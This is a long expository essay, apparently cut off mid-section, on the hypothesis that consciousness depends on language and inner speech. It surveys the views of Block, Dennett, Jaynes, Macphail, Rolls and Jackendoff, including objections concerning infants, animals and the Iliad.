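# Is consciousness a by-product of language and inner speech?

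## What the hypothesis claims

Inner speech is the silent voice in which many people talk to themselves, and philosophers have connected it with thinking since Plato. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and claim that human consciousness, or at least the deliberate, step-by-step part of it, came about when people turned speech inward and began to hear and answer themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, called human subjectivity "a remarkable byproduct of human language" on the website Edge in 2005. His opponents reply that infants and animals have experiences without language, or that people think in some medium other than words.

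Colleagues invite a woman to a party, and she isn't sure she wants to go. She asks herself, "What will it be like?" The question reminds her of earlier parties with the same people, and she says silently that Henry, an annoying colleague, will probably be there. She immediately feels how tiring an evening with him would be. She concludes, "I can't face that," and declines. This example is slightly adapted from the philosopher Keith Frankish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) uses it to raise the question in dispute, which is how the silent sentences relate to the thinking.

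Perhaps the sentences only put into words a decision already made by processes she was unaware of. Or perhaps they helped her decide by keeping her mind on one question at a time. Frankish makes a stronger claim than either. On his account, each sentence reduces a large question to a small one that she can answer automatically from memory or feeling, and the next sentence starts from that answer. He counts the sentences as part of the thinking itself because she could not have reached the decision by this route without them.

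### Kinds of consciousness

The word "consciousness" covers several things, and the hypothesis is much more plausible for some than for others. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separates them with the example of someone deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill digs up the street outside. At noon she suddenly realises that there is a deafening noise and that there has been for some time.

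On Block's reading, she heard the drill all along. There was something it was like for her to be in that room, and it included the noise. Having experience at all is phenomenal consciousness. At noon she gained access consciousness of the drill, which means that the information became available for reasoning, report and the control of action, so she could now complain about the noise. In a more intellectual version of the story, she also realises that she has been hearing it all this time, and so thinks of herself as the one who has the experience. Awareness of oneself as a subject of thoughts and experiences is self-consciousness.

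Suppose she now weighs shutting the window, which would make the room stuffy, against moving to the kitchen, and decides to move. Like the party invitation, this is a case of conscious deliberation, which is stepwise thinking that the thinker is aware of. The philosopher Tom Frankfort (2022), in *Action and Reaction*, adds that deliberation has a purpose, such as reaching a decision or solving a problem, unlike a series of idle remarks that happens to lead to a useful result.

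A sceptic can reply that perhaps her ears registered the noise before noon, but she experienced it only once she noticed it. Block admits that he relies on introspection here, and claims only that the example shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks phenomenal and access consciousness are in fact the same. This matters for the hypothesis because, if Block is right, showing that language gives people a concept of themselves, or lets them use information they could not use before, would not settle whether a creature without language feels anything. Block thinks that dogs and babies plainly do. He also framed access consciousness so that a chimpanzee can have it. He treats the ability to report a state as the best practical sign that a person has access to it, but not as a requirement.

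### Speech, symbols and inner codes

Inner speech is the silent use or imagining of a natural language, and people usually experience it as a voice in the head. A natural language is any language that a person learns, including American Sign Language. Some inner speech runs in full sentences, as when a lecturer rehearses, but much of it consists of scraps ("the meeting!") that would puzzle anyone else. Estimates of how much there is vary greatly. *Inner Speech* (Vicente and Martinez Manrique, 2011) cites one study that found it in about 26 per cent of waking conscious life on average, with wide differences between people, and another that put the figure at 75 per cent or more.

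Private speech is talking aloud to oneself. Preschool children often do it while working on a puzzle, and adults do it occasionally.

Symbolic thought is a wider category that covers any thinking with discrete signs that stand for things and combine by rules. Someone who does long division in imagined numerals is thinking symbolically, even if she doesn't say the numbers to herself. Someone who pictures a sofa to see if it will go round the corner of the stairs probably isn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that a language of thought underlies both words and pictures. It would be an inner code that nobody hears, with its own grammar, distinct from any language people speak or sign. If it exists, a person can think in combinable symbols without using words, so showing that deliberation needs symbols isn't enough to show that it needs speech.

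### Four separate claims

The hypothesis in its full form contains four claims:

1. Dependence: consciousness of the relevant kind needs language.
2. The auditory route: it runs on the system that people use to produce and hear speech.
3. Internalisation: it began as speech to other people, which then turned inward.
4. By-product: natural selection did not favour it for its own effects.

Any of the four claims can be false while others are true, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

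A deaf person who signs might rely on language to deliberate without relying on hearing. Deaf signers appear to have a counterpart of inner speech in which they visualise signs, and Vicente and Martinez Manrique cite brain imaging that links this "inner signing" to much the same region as inner speech, the left inferior frontal cortex. Dennett's claim explicitly covers signed languages as well as spoken ones. In *From Introspection to Essence*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan defends the view that inner speech always includes a representation of speech sounds, but he limits it to adults with ordinary speech and hearing. Conversely, inner speech could use every part of the speech system even if deliberation didn't depend on it, because it could be a running commentary on decisions that the brain makes elsewhere.

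The idea of internalisation comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in 1934 that children first follow other people's spoken instructions, then instruct themselves aloud (private speech), and finally do so silently (inner speech). Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, adds that inner speech keeps some of the structure of the conversations it came from, including their back-and-forth. The account is influential but open to doubt. Vicente and Martinez Manrique point out that researchers often study private speech to learn about inner speech, and so assume that the first develops into the second.

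Vygotsky described how inner speech develops in each childhood, but a claim about the origin of human consciousness concerns prehistory, when language itself was still taking shape. A modern child learns a fully formed language from fluent speakers and then turns it inward, while the first people to talk to themselves had no fluent speakers to learn from. Observations of preschool children make the prehistoric account more plausible, but they can't establish it. Neither account settles whether consciousness depends on inner speech, since inner speech could begin in conversation and still be only a habit.

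The by-product claim is also independent of the claim that consciousness depends on language. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggest that phenomenal consciousness may be a by-product of complex brains, or simply an evolutionary accident, without giving language any role. Consciousness could also depend on language without being a by-product, if ancestors who could talk themselves through a plan left more children as a result.

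### Three strengths of the dependence claim

The central claim is that consciousness depends on language and inner speech. Writers defend three versions of this claim, from weaker to stronger, with very different implications for consciousness in babies.

The mildest claim, the aid claim, is that inner speech helps deliberation. It has good support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, experiments indicate that inner speech makes it easier to plan, switch between tasks and hold back impulsive responses, though it isn't essential to any of these. But words do not always help. Vicente and Martinez Manrique describe experiments in which people watched a video of someone and later had to pick that person out of a line-up. Those who spent the time in between describing the person in words did worse than those who spent it reading an unrelated text.

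According to the vehicle claim, conscious deliberation consists of inner speech, so it cannot happen without words. Frankfort comes close to this view. He imagines choosing from a menu, or deciding whether to follow a partner abroad, and finds it inconceivable that he would do so without talking to himself: "what would I be conscious of as I deliberated, if not sentences"? His report about himself is weak evidence about other people, because someone who always deliberates in words will struggle to imagine doing it any other way. Frankfort's official thesis is the more careful one that inner speech is often, perhaps typically, involved.

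The philosopher Wade Munroe uses mental arithmetic to work out a position between the aid claim and the vehicle claim. Someone who has to carry a six repeats "six" silently until she needs it. On the model of working memory that Munroe adopts, she retains only the sound of the word and must interpret it again before she can use the number. If so, she could not complete the sum without the inner word. Munroe does not conclude from this that the word is itself part of the reasoning, since the reasoning could depend on the word without including it.

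Dennett's subject claim is that without language there is no subject of experience, so there is nothing it is like to be a creature that lacks language. This claim is about phenomenal consciousness, whereas the aid and vehicle claims are only about deliberation and are compatible with infants and animals feeling as much as anyone supposes they do.

| | Aid claim | Vehicle claim | Subject claim |
|---|---|---|---|
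| Infant | Can have experiences; lacks one useful tool for thinking | Can have experiences; does not yet consciously deliberate | Responds to pain and learns, but is not yet a subject who has the pain |
| Chimpanzee | Can have experiences and weigh options without words | Can have experiences and solve problems, but never by conscious deliberation | Behaves cleverly, but never becomes a subject in this sense |
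| Adult who has lost language | Deliberates less well | Keeps experience; loses conscious deliberation if inner speech has gone too | Remains a subject, provided that learning language once was enough |

The proviso in the last cell comes from the wording of Dennett's statement, which makes *acquiring* a language the precondition. The neurobiologist William Calvin (2005), in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, agreed that what matters is learning a language, not still having it afterwards. If early learning organises the brain in a lasting way, a stroke that later destroys a woman's language need not undo that organisation. If she is obviously still conscious, she is a counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires a continuing capacity for language, but not to Dennett's claim.

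So evidence against a weaker one of the three claims does not necessarily refute the stronger ones. The same patient is strong evidence against the vehicle claim if she has no inner speech left but can still weigh up a decision and knows that she is doing so. Her loss of inner speech has to be established separately, because people who can no longer speak aloud may still have it. The most relevant cases for the subject claim are creatures that never had language, but they cannot report what, if anything, they feel.

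### What "by-product" means

An adaptation is a trait that spread because of an effect it had on survival or reproduction. A by-product exists because it comes with an adaptation, not because of anything it does itself. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, give the whiteness of bones as an example. Bones contain a lot of calcium, presumably because it makes them strong, and calcium also makes them white. The whiteness never helped anyone survive. The navel, left behind by the umbilical cord, is another by-product.

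A third possibility is exaptation, in which a trait that arose for one reason, or for none, is later put to a new use. Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the word in *Exaptation* because biologists had been using "adaptation" in two senses, one based on how a trait arose and the other on its current use. In an example they took from Darwin, the gaps between a young mammal's unfused skull bones help it through the birth canal, and may be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, and they only have to climb out of a broken egg. The gaps must therefore have arisen for some other reason, and mammals later benefited from them. Feathers may have a similar history, if they first kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly.

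Calling a trait a by-product is a claim about why it exists, not about whether it has effects now. The hypothesis that consciousness is a by-product therefore differs from epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects. Robinson and his co-authors illustrate the difference with the colour of the brain. The human cortex is pinkish-grey, and no ancestor had more children because of it, but the colour still reflects light. Similarly, a reading lamp's bulb gives off heat only because heat is a common consequence of making light, but the heat can still burn a finger. Selection cannot favour a trait that has no effects, so if consciousness had none, it would have to be a by-product or an accident, but being a by-product does not imply having no effects.

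In *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025) traces some of the confusion to the word "function", which can mean what a trait does for an animal during its life or the contribution to fitness that explains why the trait evolved. Inner speech can have a function in the first sense but not the second. It may help a woman decide about a party every week, although natural selection favoured language only because it let people talk to each other.

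Buss and colleagues insist that anyone who proposes a by-product generally has to name the adaptation it comes with and explain why the two come together, so being unable to think of an advantage is not enough. Here the adaptation would presumably be language as a means of communication. The hypothesis still lacks a reason why a creature able to talk to others should also end up talking to itself, and why that should make it conscious in any of the senses above. Even a good reason would explain only the origin. If self-talk started as a side effect, and people who used it to plan then left more descendants, it would by now be an exaptation.

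## The view that language creates the conscious subject

Dennett had already suggested in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) why creatures that talk to each other should end up talking to themselves. He imagined early humans with a simple form of speech. When one of them got stuck on a task, she would make a sound to ask for help, and anyone nearby who knew something useful would say it. Everyone asked at some times and answered at others, so they all had the habit of responding to a question with whatever they knew. One day someone asked for help when nobody else was within earshot. Hearing her own question triggered the habit, and she answered it.

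Dennett's view of the brain would explain why she had to ask a question whose answer she must have known. He thinks of the brain as many specialised systems working at the same time, and he supposes that many of them had no direct connection to one another. One system could hold information that another needed but have no way to pass it on. Speaking aloud sent the information out through the mouth and back in through the ears, which he called a "virtual wire". Something similar may happen when a man who has lost his keys asks himself aloud where he last had them, and hears himself say "the post office".

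Asking and answering oneself aloud was slow, and anyone nearby, including rivals, could overhear. Dennett supposes that people began to mutter and eventually made no sound. The question still prompted the answer, but the whole exchange now took place inside the brain.

Dennett offered this as an account of what could have happened, not as history. *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* (1986) had defended the method by comparing it to research on the origin of life, where scientists also have to begin with plausible stories because no record survives. The comparison is a little generous, since chemists can test a proposed reaction in the lab. Still, the story shows how self-talk could have begun without anyone planning it, and why it would have been useful. It doesn't yet explain consciousness, because information could travel from one part of the brain to another through the ears without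 anyone feeling anything new.

### A serial machine on a parallel brain

Dennett thinks that human consciousness is a virtual machine, a pattern of activity that makes one machine behave like another. A modern laptop, for example, can run a program that makes it behave like a 1980s games console, although there is no console inside it. The brain does many things at once, but people seem to think of one thing after another, much as a conventional computer carries out one instruction after another. Dennett attributes this to habits that children pick up from the people around them, including talking to themselves, which train the brain to take things one at a time.

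Dennett concluded that consciousness is largely a product of culture. Block, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, quotes him as saying that human consciousness is "too recent an innovation to be hard-wired into the innate machinery" and that it is "a huge complex of memes". A meme, a term coined by the biologist Richard Dawkins, is an idea or habit, such as the alphabet, that spreads from person to person by copying.

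Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, described how the process might go in one child. A mother says, "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" The child has little idea what the words mean but likes repeating them, at the stove and elsewhere. Soon he talks to himself during much of what he does, mixing nonsense, half-understood words and a few words he understands. Dennett's main point is that the habit of labelling comes before understanding. Once a label is familiar enough to stand out, the child can use it to pick out some part of his experience and return to that part later.

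Dennett illustrates the use of labels by imagining that he falls over a cliff and resolves, "I mustn't do that again!" He then has to work out what "that" was. It might have been moving his left leg forward, walking before supper, or walking while the daffodils were in bloom. These are all poor answers, but someone who can put them into words can consider and reject them one at a time. Dennett compares language to high-speed photography, which let people study a galloping horse at their leisure. A rat also learns from its mistakes, but usually by slow training, and it can't easily apply what it has learned to an unrelated problem.

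The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought Dennett had this backwards. On their view, human brains could already turn their own knowledge into a form they could reuse elsewhere, and our ability to use language is one result. Dennett told his story about the stove as part of his reply to them, and admitted it was "laughably crude". The story also doesn't explain why a child differs from a parrot, which repeats words in the situations where it heard them but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't go on to analyse its past mistakes. Something about the child's brain must make the difference, and it could be the ability Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described.

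In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) accepted that humans are probably not the only creatures that can test an action in an inner model of the world before risking it, but he doubted that other animals could do this with just any idea. He asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, which they could do at once because he had suggested it in words. He wondered, without claiming to know, whether a laboratory chimpanzee familiar with men, ropes and dustbins could ever get itself to imagine such a thing.

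### What Dennett claimed in 2005

In a 2005 statement on Edge, Dennett wrote that he believed but could not yet prove that consciousness "in the strong sense of there being a subject, an I" depends on language. He thought animals and babies lack consciousness in this sense, but denied that this would make it acceptable to hurt them. In his view, children aren't born with the abilities that make a person and don't need to be, because a normal upbringing supplies them.

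He listed three findings that would prove him right:

1. A well-confirmed model of the adult brain would show that consciousness depends on signals looping between distant regions, and that people lay down and maintain these loops by stimulating themselves with language.
2. The model would explain why a nervous system without the loops has no unity, so that nothing about it would make it one "I" and not a "we".
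3. Experiments would show that ordinary adult experience depends on representing oneself as related to things, for example as the person who is looking at the cup. (Dennett took this idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.) They would also show that animals never need this ability for the clever things they do, and that they can't appreciate much of what people take for granted.

Dennett said he would be wrong if normal development in the womb or in infancy already provided the unifying pathways, and if mammals in general had them once mature enough. Some evidence points that way. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that all the major long-distance fibre tracts are in place at birth, though still immature. It also cites recordings from babies of 5, 12 and 15 months, whose brains produced a counterpart of an electrical pattern that some neuroscientists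 treat as a signature of conscious processing in adults. At five months, babies do not yet talk, either aloud or silently. The recordings don't refute Dennett outright, however, because he asked for pathways that unite the brain in the particular way consciousness requires, and he gave no test for recognising them.

His own positive evidence was thin. He pointed out that an ant colony coordinates its behaviour very well, although he assumed there is nothing it is like to be an ant colony. He said the same of a pair of oxen, even if there is something it is like to be one ox. He inferred that rabbits, whales and chimpanzees might also get by with "somewhat disunified brains". But even if some animals can coordinate without unity, it doesn't follow that mammals do. Two oxen in a yoke have separate brains, while the parts of a single ox's brain exchange signals all the time.

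Dennett thought that "a great deal" of human consciousness consists of talking silently to oneself, but he also corrected the common misreading that all of it does. He claimed that the ability to talk to oneself brings other abilities with it, such as reviewing, musing, rehearsing and recollecting. Without them, events in the nervous system would mostly have their effects in a "ballistic" fashion, meaning that they could not be called back once started, and would leave no memories. So a woman who watches a sunset without thinking in words can be fully conscious, because she is able to dwell on it. If a nervous system could come to sustain all these abilities without language, he wrote, "then I am wrong". This test is more practical than the one about pathways, since researchers can look for signs of memory and rehearsal in animal behaviour.

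### Jaynes and the invention of inner space

The psychologist Julian Jaynes claimed in *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) that people built cities and wrote laws before anyone was conscious. Dennett's 1986 essay was a sympathetic account of Jaynes's work.

Jaynes's claim is less absurd given how narrowly he defined "consciousness". *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, a lecture that summarises his theory, argues that people can perceive, learn, speak and even reason without it. One of his favourite pieces of evidence is a 1901 experiment in which Karl Marbe asked his professors, who were practised at observing their own minds, to judge which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. They were conscious of the problem and of the weights, but the answer came to them without any act of judging that they could observe.

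Jaynes is left with the inner space in which people seem to look at their thoughts. When asked to remember their last swim, most people see themselves in the water from outside, perhaps from above, a view they never had. Jaynes calls the space "mind-space" and the one who seems to look the "analog I". A third feature of consciousness, for Jaynes, is that people arrange what they find in this space into stories with a before and an after.

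He thought that people had built this space out of metaphors. Someone long ago who had just solved a problem, and had no word for what had happened, might have said, "I see it!" Seeing takes place in physical space and requires someone to do it, so the word suggests both a place and an observer. After many repetitions, solutions seemed to lie in an inner place where an observer looked at them. English still has hundreds of these metaphors, such as approaching a problem from a certain viewpoint or keeping something at the back of one's mind. Every child has to learn this way of thinking again from the language of adults.

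Before that, Jaynes believed, people had a "bicameral", or two-chambered, mind. One part made decisions and the other carried them out, and neither was conscious. People got through most of the day on habit. When something new came up, the stress of having to decide set off a hallucinated voice, which they took for a god and obeyed, since they had no inner space in which to question it. Jaynes thought these voices helped hold the first large towns together, because everyone carried the ruler's orders in their heads. He suggested that the voices came from the right half of the brain and that the left half obeyed, but said the theory didn't depend on this.

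Jaynes argued that the arrangement failed during the second millennium BC. Populations grew, disasters drove peoples from their homes, and writing weakened the voices, because a written command is easier to ignore than a hallucinated one. People tried to recover the lost instructions by casting lots and inspecting the organs of sacrificed animals, and eventually learned to decide for themselves. Jaynes dated the change to between about 1400 and 600 BC, which would make consciousness roughly 3,000 years old.

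Jaynes and Dennett give inner speech different roles. In Dennett's story, an ancestor starts to become a subject by habitually asking questions and answering them herself. Jaynes's bicameral man also hears speech that his own brain has produced, but he only obeys it, and it makes him no more conscious. For Jaynes, language makes people conscious by supplying metaphors, so a voice in the head isn't enough. Dennett said he would happily drop the hallucinations from Jaynes's theory and keep the idea of a change in the mind's "software".

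### What the *Iliad* can show

Jaynes's most famous evidence is the *Iliad*, the Greek epic about the Trojan War. In its oldest parts, he claims, nobody introspects, reminisces or deliberates. Whenever a character faces a significant choice, a god tells him what to do and he does it. *Greek Zombies* (Sleutels, 2006), a partial defence of Jaynes, gives the example of King Agamemnon, who took a captive woman from the warrior Achilles and later insists that Zeus, not he, was the cause.

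But the poem also contains plain cases of deliberation. In Book 22, the Trojan hero Hector waits alone outside the city wall as Achilles approaches. He considers going back inside, but expects a comrade to reproach him for ignoring good advice. He wonders whether he could lay down his weapons and offer to return Helen, but concludes that Achilles would kill him unarmed, so he decides to fight. He says all this to his own heart, and no god gives him an order during the speech. Odysseus debates with himself similarly in Book 11, when he is cut off among the enemy.

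Jaynes admits exceptions in the Iliad, including a long speech by Achilles in Book 9, and points out that other people added to the poem for centuries. These passages may be later additions, but he would need to show this on independent grounds, such as their vocabulary. If he calls them late because they contain deliberation, no deliberation in the poem could count as evidence against his theory.

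The characters also deceive each other, which is hard to do without a plan. Block (1977) stresses this in *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?*, a newspaper review of Jaynes's book. Patroclus puts on Achilles's armour to frighten the Trojans, and a Trojan spy is murdered after a false promise of safety gets him to give up military secrets. Although Jaynes could say that the deceivers only followed voices, Block replies that if Odysseus hallucinated a voice telling him to build a wooden horse and hide soldiers in it, he still devised the trick, because the voice was his own.

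Even a poem with no deliberation in it would be weak evidence about the people who recited it. Sleutels, who wants to take Jaynes seriously, concedes that missing words don't show a missing concept, since the texts may have been lost or people may have had the concept but no occasion to write it down. He thinks Jaynes has a better argument, based on what the texts do contain. They describe a different kind of mind, one that receives commands from outside, and if people sincerely described themselves like that, they probably lacked the modern concept of consciousness. Block has a simpler explanation. The ancients thought much as people do now but had a false theory of how they thought, and people who believe that outside forces control them still make decisions.

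Jaynes's other comparison has a similar weakness. He contrasts the Book of Amos, from about 800 BC, in which a shepherd speaks the words of God, with Ecclesiastes, from about 200 BC, whose author reflects on his own life and on time. He chose them because each has a single author and a fairly firm date. But Amos is prophecy and Ecclesiastes is philosophical reflection, and texts in such different genres could differ as much even if they were written in the same week.

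The late date is also a problem because peoples who had no contact with the Near East would have had to learn consciousness separately or do without it. According to Block's review, Jaynes held that the Incas lacked it until the Spanish arrived, and his main reason was that the Spanish conquered them so easily. Smallpox and a recent civil war explain the easy conquest at least as well. Jaynes recognized that an advanced early culture like Sumer challenged his theory. A weaker version, in which consciousness began soon after language and existed for a time alongside the voices, would remove the difficulty, but he rejected it because it was "almost unfalsifiable". The version he kept fits poorly with the texts he chose to test it on.

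### Can a thing depend on its own concept?

In a second review, in 1981, Block made a more basic objection. Even if Jaynes had all the history right, he would have shown only when people acquired the concept of consciousness. They could have been conscious long before that, just as gravity existed before Newton had a concept of it.

Dennett replied that some things can't exist before there is a concept of them. A community without the concept of money may have discs of metal, but it has no money. Nobody could play baseball before anyone had the concept of baseball. His main example is morality. When a lion kills a wildebeest, there is no wrongness for the lion to notice, because right and wrong exist only among creatures that have those concepts. Dennett takes Jaynes to be saying, "to put it really somewhat paradoxically", that consciousness also can't exist before there is a concept of it.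 He avoids circularity by allowing that concepts can be unconscious, so people could have formed a concept of consciousness before they were conscious.

The reply shows that Block's objection isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that consciousness is more like money than like gravity. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money. A toothache doesn't seem to depend in this way on anyone treating it as a toothache, so Dennett needed a separate argument that it does.

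Block later argued that Dennett's thesis is either false or banal, depending on which kind of consciousness culture is supposed to have created. Culture affects what experience is like, but it also affects feet, which look different after years in pointed shoes, and nobody thinks that culture created feet. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, began to learn language at about seven, and Block thinks it absurd to wonder whether she first tasted food then. Access consciousness isn't a cultural product either, since dogs use what they perceive to guide what they do. Chimpanzees that see a painted spot on their faces in a mirror try to wipe it off, so they seem to have a simple form of self-consciousness as well. More elaborate forms obviously do need culture, since nobody can think of herself as the chair of a department without the concept of a chair.

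Dennett answered that Block was begging the question, because the argument relied on a division between phenomenal and access consciousness that Dennett rejected. Block replied that he could do without the division. Dennett had described consciousness as "cerebral celebrity", meaning that some contents gain enough influence in the brain to affect memory and behaviour. Even if consciousness is only this, Block argued, it is plainly a biological fact about people that some contents gain such influence.

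Sleutels complains that Block mostly appeals to intuition, calling the opposing view "ridiculous" or "ludicrous" without showing what is wrong with it. Sleutels shares these intuitions but distrusts them, because people have often mistaken the habits of their own time for facts of nature. Philosophers disagree about how much such intuitions should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* contrasts John Searle, who gives everyday judgements about dogs more weight than philosophical doubts, with Peter Carruthers, who argued in 1989 that his theory was strong enough to override people's sympathy for animals.

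Sleutels has a point about the tone, but Block's dilemma still needs an answer. The most promising one is in Dennett's 2005 statement, which requires only a language and no concept of consciousness, so the comparison with gravity doesn't apply. The abilities he names there, to review, rehearse and recollect at will, are interesting, and it isn't obvious that anyone could have them all without language. If that is what he means by consciousness, the thesis is neither banal nor clearly false. But it then leaves open whether a baby's toothache hurts, unless some further argument connects these abilities to feeling pain.

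### Macphail and Rolls

Euan Macphail, a psychologist who worked on animal intelligence, tried to connect language directly with pain. His book *The Evolution of Consciousness* (1998) treats the capacity for language as a basic divide between humans and other animals. Anthony Freeman's review of the book, *The pleasure principle and beyond* (Times Higher Education, 1999), sets out the reasoning. Macphail separates self-consciousness, which concerns knowledge, from "feeling consciousness", which includes pleasure and pain and is more fundamental. He argues that behaviour can never prove that an animal is in pain, since an actor could behave the same way and feel nothing.

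He then looks for a function that feeling serves and finds none. A reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove faster than a felt pain and a decision could. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing, yet they can guess what is in front of them well above chance, so taking in information doesn't seem to require experience. If feeling has no function, Macphail reasons, natural selection can't explain it. He looks instead to language, which only humans have. He suggests that an inborn capacity for language lets infants form a concept of self, and speculates that feeling requires a self to have it.

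Each stage of this argument can be challenged. A reflex may protect a hand, but it takes pain to keep someone off a sprained ankle for a week. People with blindsight often guess only when prompted, so they lack something useful. Language is also not the only thing that sets humans apart, and it may not do so as sharply as Macphail thought. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* describes dolphins that obeyed new five-part commands, such as one to take the hoop on the right to the frisbee at the top, and criticises Macphail for undervaluing such work. Corballis (2020), in *Crossing the Rubicon*, likewise finds more continuity between humans and their ancestors than Macphail allowed.

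Macphail's argument depends on separating a feeling from everything it does in the brain, which Dennett thinks makes no sense. They also disagree about where the self comes from. Dennett thinks that culture installs it through habits such as talking to oneself, whereas Macphail derives it from a capacity for language that children are born with, and his account doesn't require them to talk to themselves.

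The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls agrees with Dennett that what matters is being able to correct one's own plans. In *The Brain and Emotion* (1999), he considers a plan with several steps that has gone wrong. Suppose a woman offers to lend her neighbour a ladder so that he will help her with the roof, and he doesn't turn up. The simple lesson, "don't lend ladders", may be wrong. To find the faulty step, she has to think about the thoughts that made up the plan, including what she assumed he wanted and what she expected to follow from it. She needs syntax to do this, meaning rules that keep track of which symbol goes with which, so that "he owes me" doesn't turn into "I owe him".

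Rolls proposes that consciousness is what it feels like to be a system that has syntactic thoughts about its own syntactic thoughts. In his view, pains and tastes feel like something because they enter this system and play a part in its planning. An animal without such a system could still have emotions that guide its behaviour, but those emotions might not feel like anything.

Rolls's symbols could belong to an inner code like Fodor's language of thought instead of a natural language. He thinks the system evolved because correcting long plans is useful, which would make the capacity for thoughts about thoughts an adaptation, whereas Dennett describes subjectivity as a by-product of language. The two accounts have the same gap, however. Rolls explains well why a planner would benefit from thinking about its thoughts, but his claim that doing so feels like something is a further proposal,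 which he finds plausible but does not derive from the rest of his account.

### From "no subject" to "no experience"

Dennett, Macphail and Rolls differ over what language does, and Jaynes differs from all of them over when it did it. But an argument that babies and animals have no experience can be put together from what they share:

1. Every experience belongs to a subject.
2. A brain has a subject only if it has a special organisation, which lets it represent itself or hold its activities together.
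3. Only language, or something with the structure of language, can give a brain this organisation.
4. Babies and animals have no language.
5. Therefore, babies and animals have no organised subject.
6. Therefore, they have no experience.

Critics can dispute the third premise, as Clark and Karmiloff-Smith do, and the dolphin evidence casts a little doubt on the fourth. The weakest step is the last one, from "no organised subject" to "no experience". That step works only if "subject" means the same thing in the first two premises, and it probably doesn't. The first premise is hard to deny if a subject is just whoever has the experience. If a burn hurts, it hurts someone, and that someone might be a dog. In the second premise, a subject needs much more: a concept of self for Macphail, a unified nervous system for Dennett, an inner observer for Jaynes, and the capacity for thoughts about thoughts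 for Rolls. A dog could lack all of these and still feel the pain of a burn, which would make it a subject in the first sense.

*The Moral Insignificance of Self-consciousness* distinguishes two senses of self-consciousness that the argument blurs. One is the capacity to think of oneself as oneself. The other is a property that experiences themselves may have, of being *for* the one who has them. A man who wakes with a cramp in his leg feels it as his own before he has thought anything about himself. It is easy to believe that language gives people the capacity to think of themselves as themselves, but much harder to believe that the man feels the cramp as his own because he has language.

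A person can accept that self-awareness needs language and still deny that consciousness does. The clinical review *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* describes self-awareness as largely dependent on preserved language, but treats it as an extension of consciousness. If so, a patient who has lost self-awareness could still be conscious.

Dennett's best reply is to ask what would be left of a pain without its further effects on the person. *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (Dennett, 2018) argues that the proper question about any content that reaches consciousness is "then what happens?" An adult with a burn remembers it, dreads the next one, wonders whether it will scar and tells her sister about it. If everything of this kind were removed, Dennett doubts that anyone would still be having a pain. There would only be events in a nervous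 system. Anyone who insists that it would still hurt needs to explain what the hurting consists in, not just assert that it would be there.

This is a serious challenge, and people who believe in an inner feeling separate from all its effects have trouble answering it. But it doesn't establish Dennett's conclusion, because a burn also has many effects on a dog, which yelps, licks its paw, limps for days and stays away from the stove. The dog doesn't tell anyone about the burn or wonder about scars, so by his standard it has less than the woman has, but it still has something. Dennett accepted in 2005 that selfhood may develop gradually, and that events may only gradually become experiences. If so, an animal that remembers and anticipates without words may already be partly a subject of experience. Language would then enlarge a subject that already existed in part, rather than being a precondition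 for having one.

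## The view that inner speech carries conscious thought

On a more modest view, dogs and babies can have experiences, and even thoughts, but conscious thinking requires language. A baby can feel hungry, but only someone with a language can consciously think, "Lunch isn't for an hour, so I'd better have a biscuit now." Supporters agree that people often learn what they are thinking by hearing themselves say it silently, but disagree about how the silent words relate to the thought.

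In the party invitation example, the words might express an existing thought, aid the thinking, or be part of the thinking itself, as the vehicle claim requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that these possibilities are compatible. When a man on a bus says silently, "I left the oven on," the sentence may express a thought he had a moment earlier and also keep the oven in his mind until he remembers that his flatmate is at home.

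### Jackendoff's handle

The linguist Ray Jackendoff thinks that inner speech expresses thoughts and aids thinking, but that the thoughts are always unconscious. In *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech* (Jackendoff and Lobina, 2020), he describes a sentence as linked structures of sound, grammar and meaning. The word "cat", for example, links a pronunciation, the category of noun, and what a person knows about cats. Words often match meaning only loosely. When one waiter tells another that the ham sandwich in the corner wants more coffee, both think of a customer, though no word in the sentence mentions one.

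Jackendoff argues that people are conscious of the sound of their inner speech but not of its meaning. Anyone can count the syllables in "banana", but specialists still can't agree on how to analyse the meanings of simple words, which would be odd if people could inspect meanings directly. People can also hear the nonsense phrase "otkin adarab utal" in their heads as something like language, so sound alone is enough for the experience. A meaning without its sound doesn't produce that experience. A woman with a word on the tip of her tongue knows what she wants to say well enough to reject "salacious" when a friend suggests it, but she experiences only a blank and perhaps a feeling that a meaning is there.

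The last example doesn't clearly favour Jackendoff. The woman rejects "salacious" because it doesn't fit what she has in mind, and she could say so. Jackendoff has to suppose that her brain compares the two meanings unconsciously and that she is aware only of the result. That may be right, but someone who thinks she is conscious of the meaning itself can explain the case just as well.

He has other reasons for separating thought from language. In the summary of a talk at Indiana University, he points out that people can express the same thought in different languages, and that apes and babies think without any language. He concludes that reasoning works on meanings rather than sounds, since nothing about the sound of "cat" implies that a cat is an animal.

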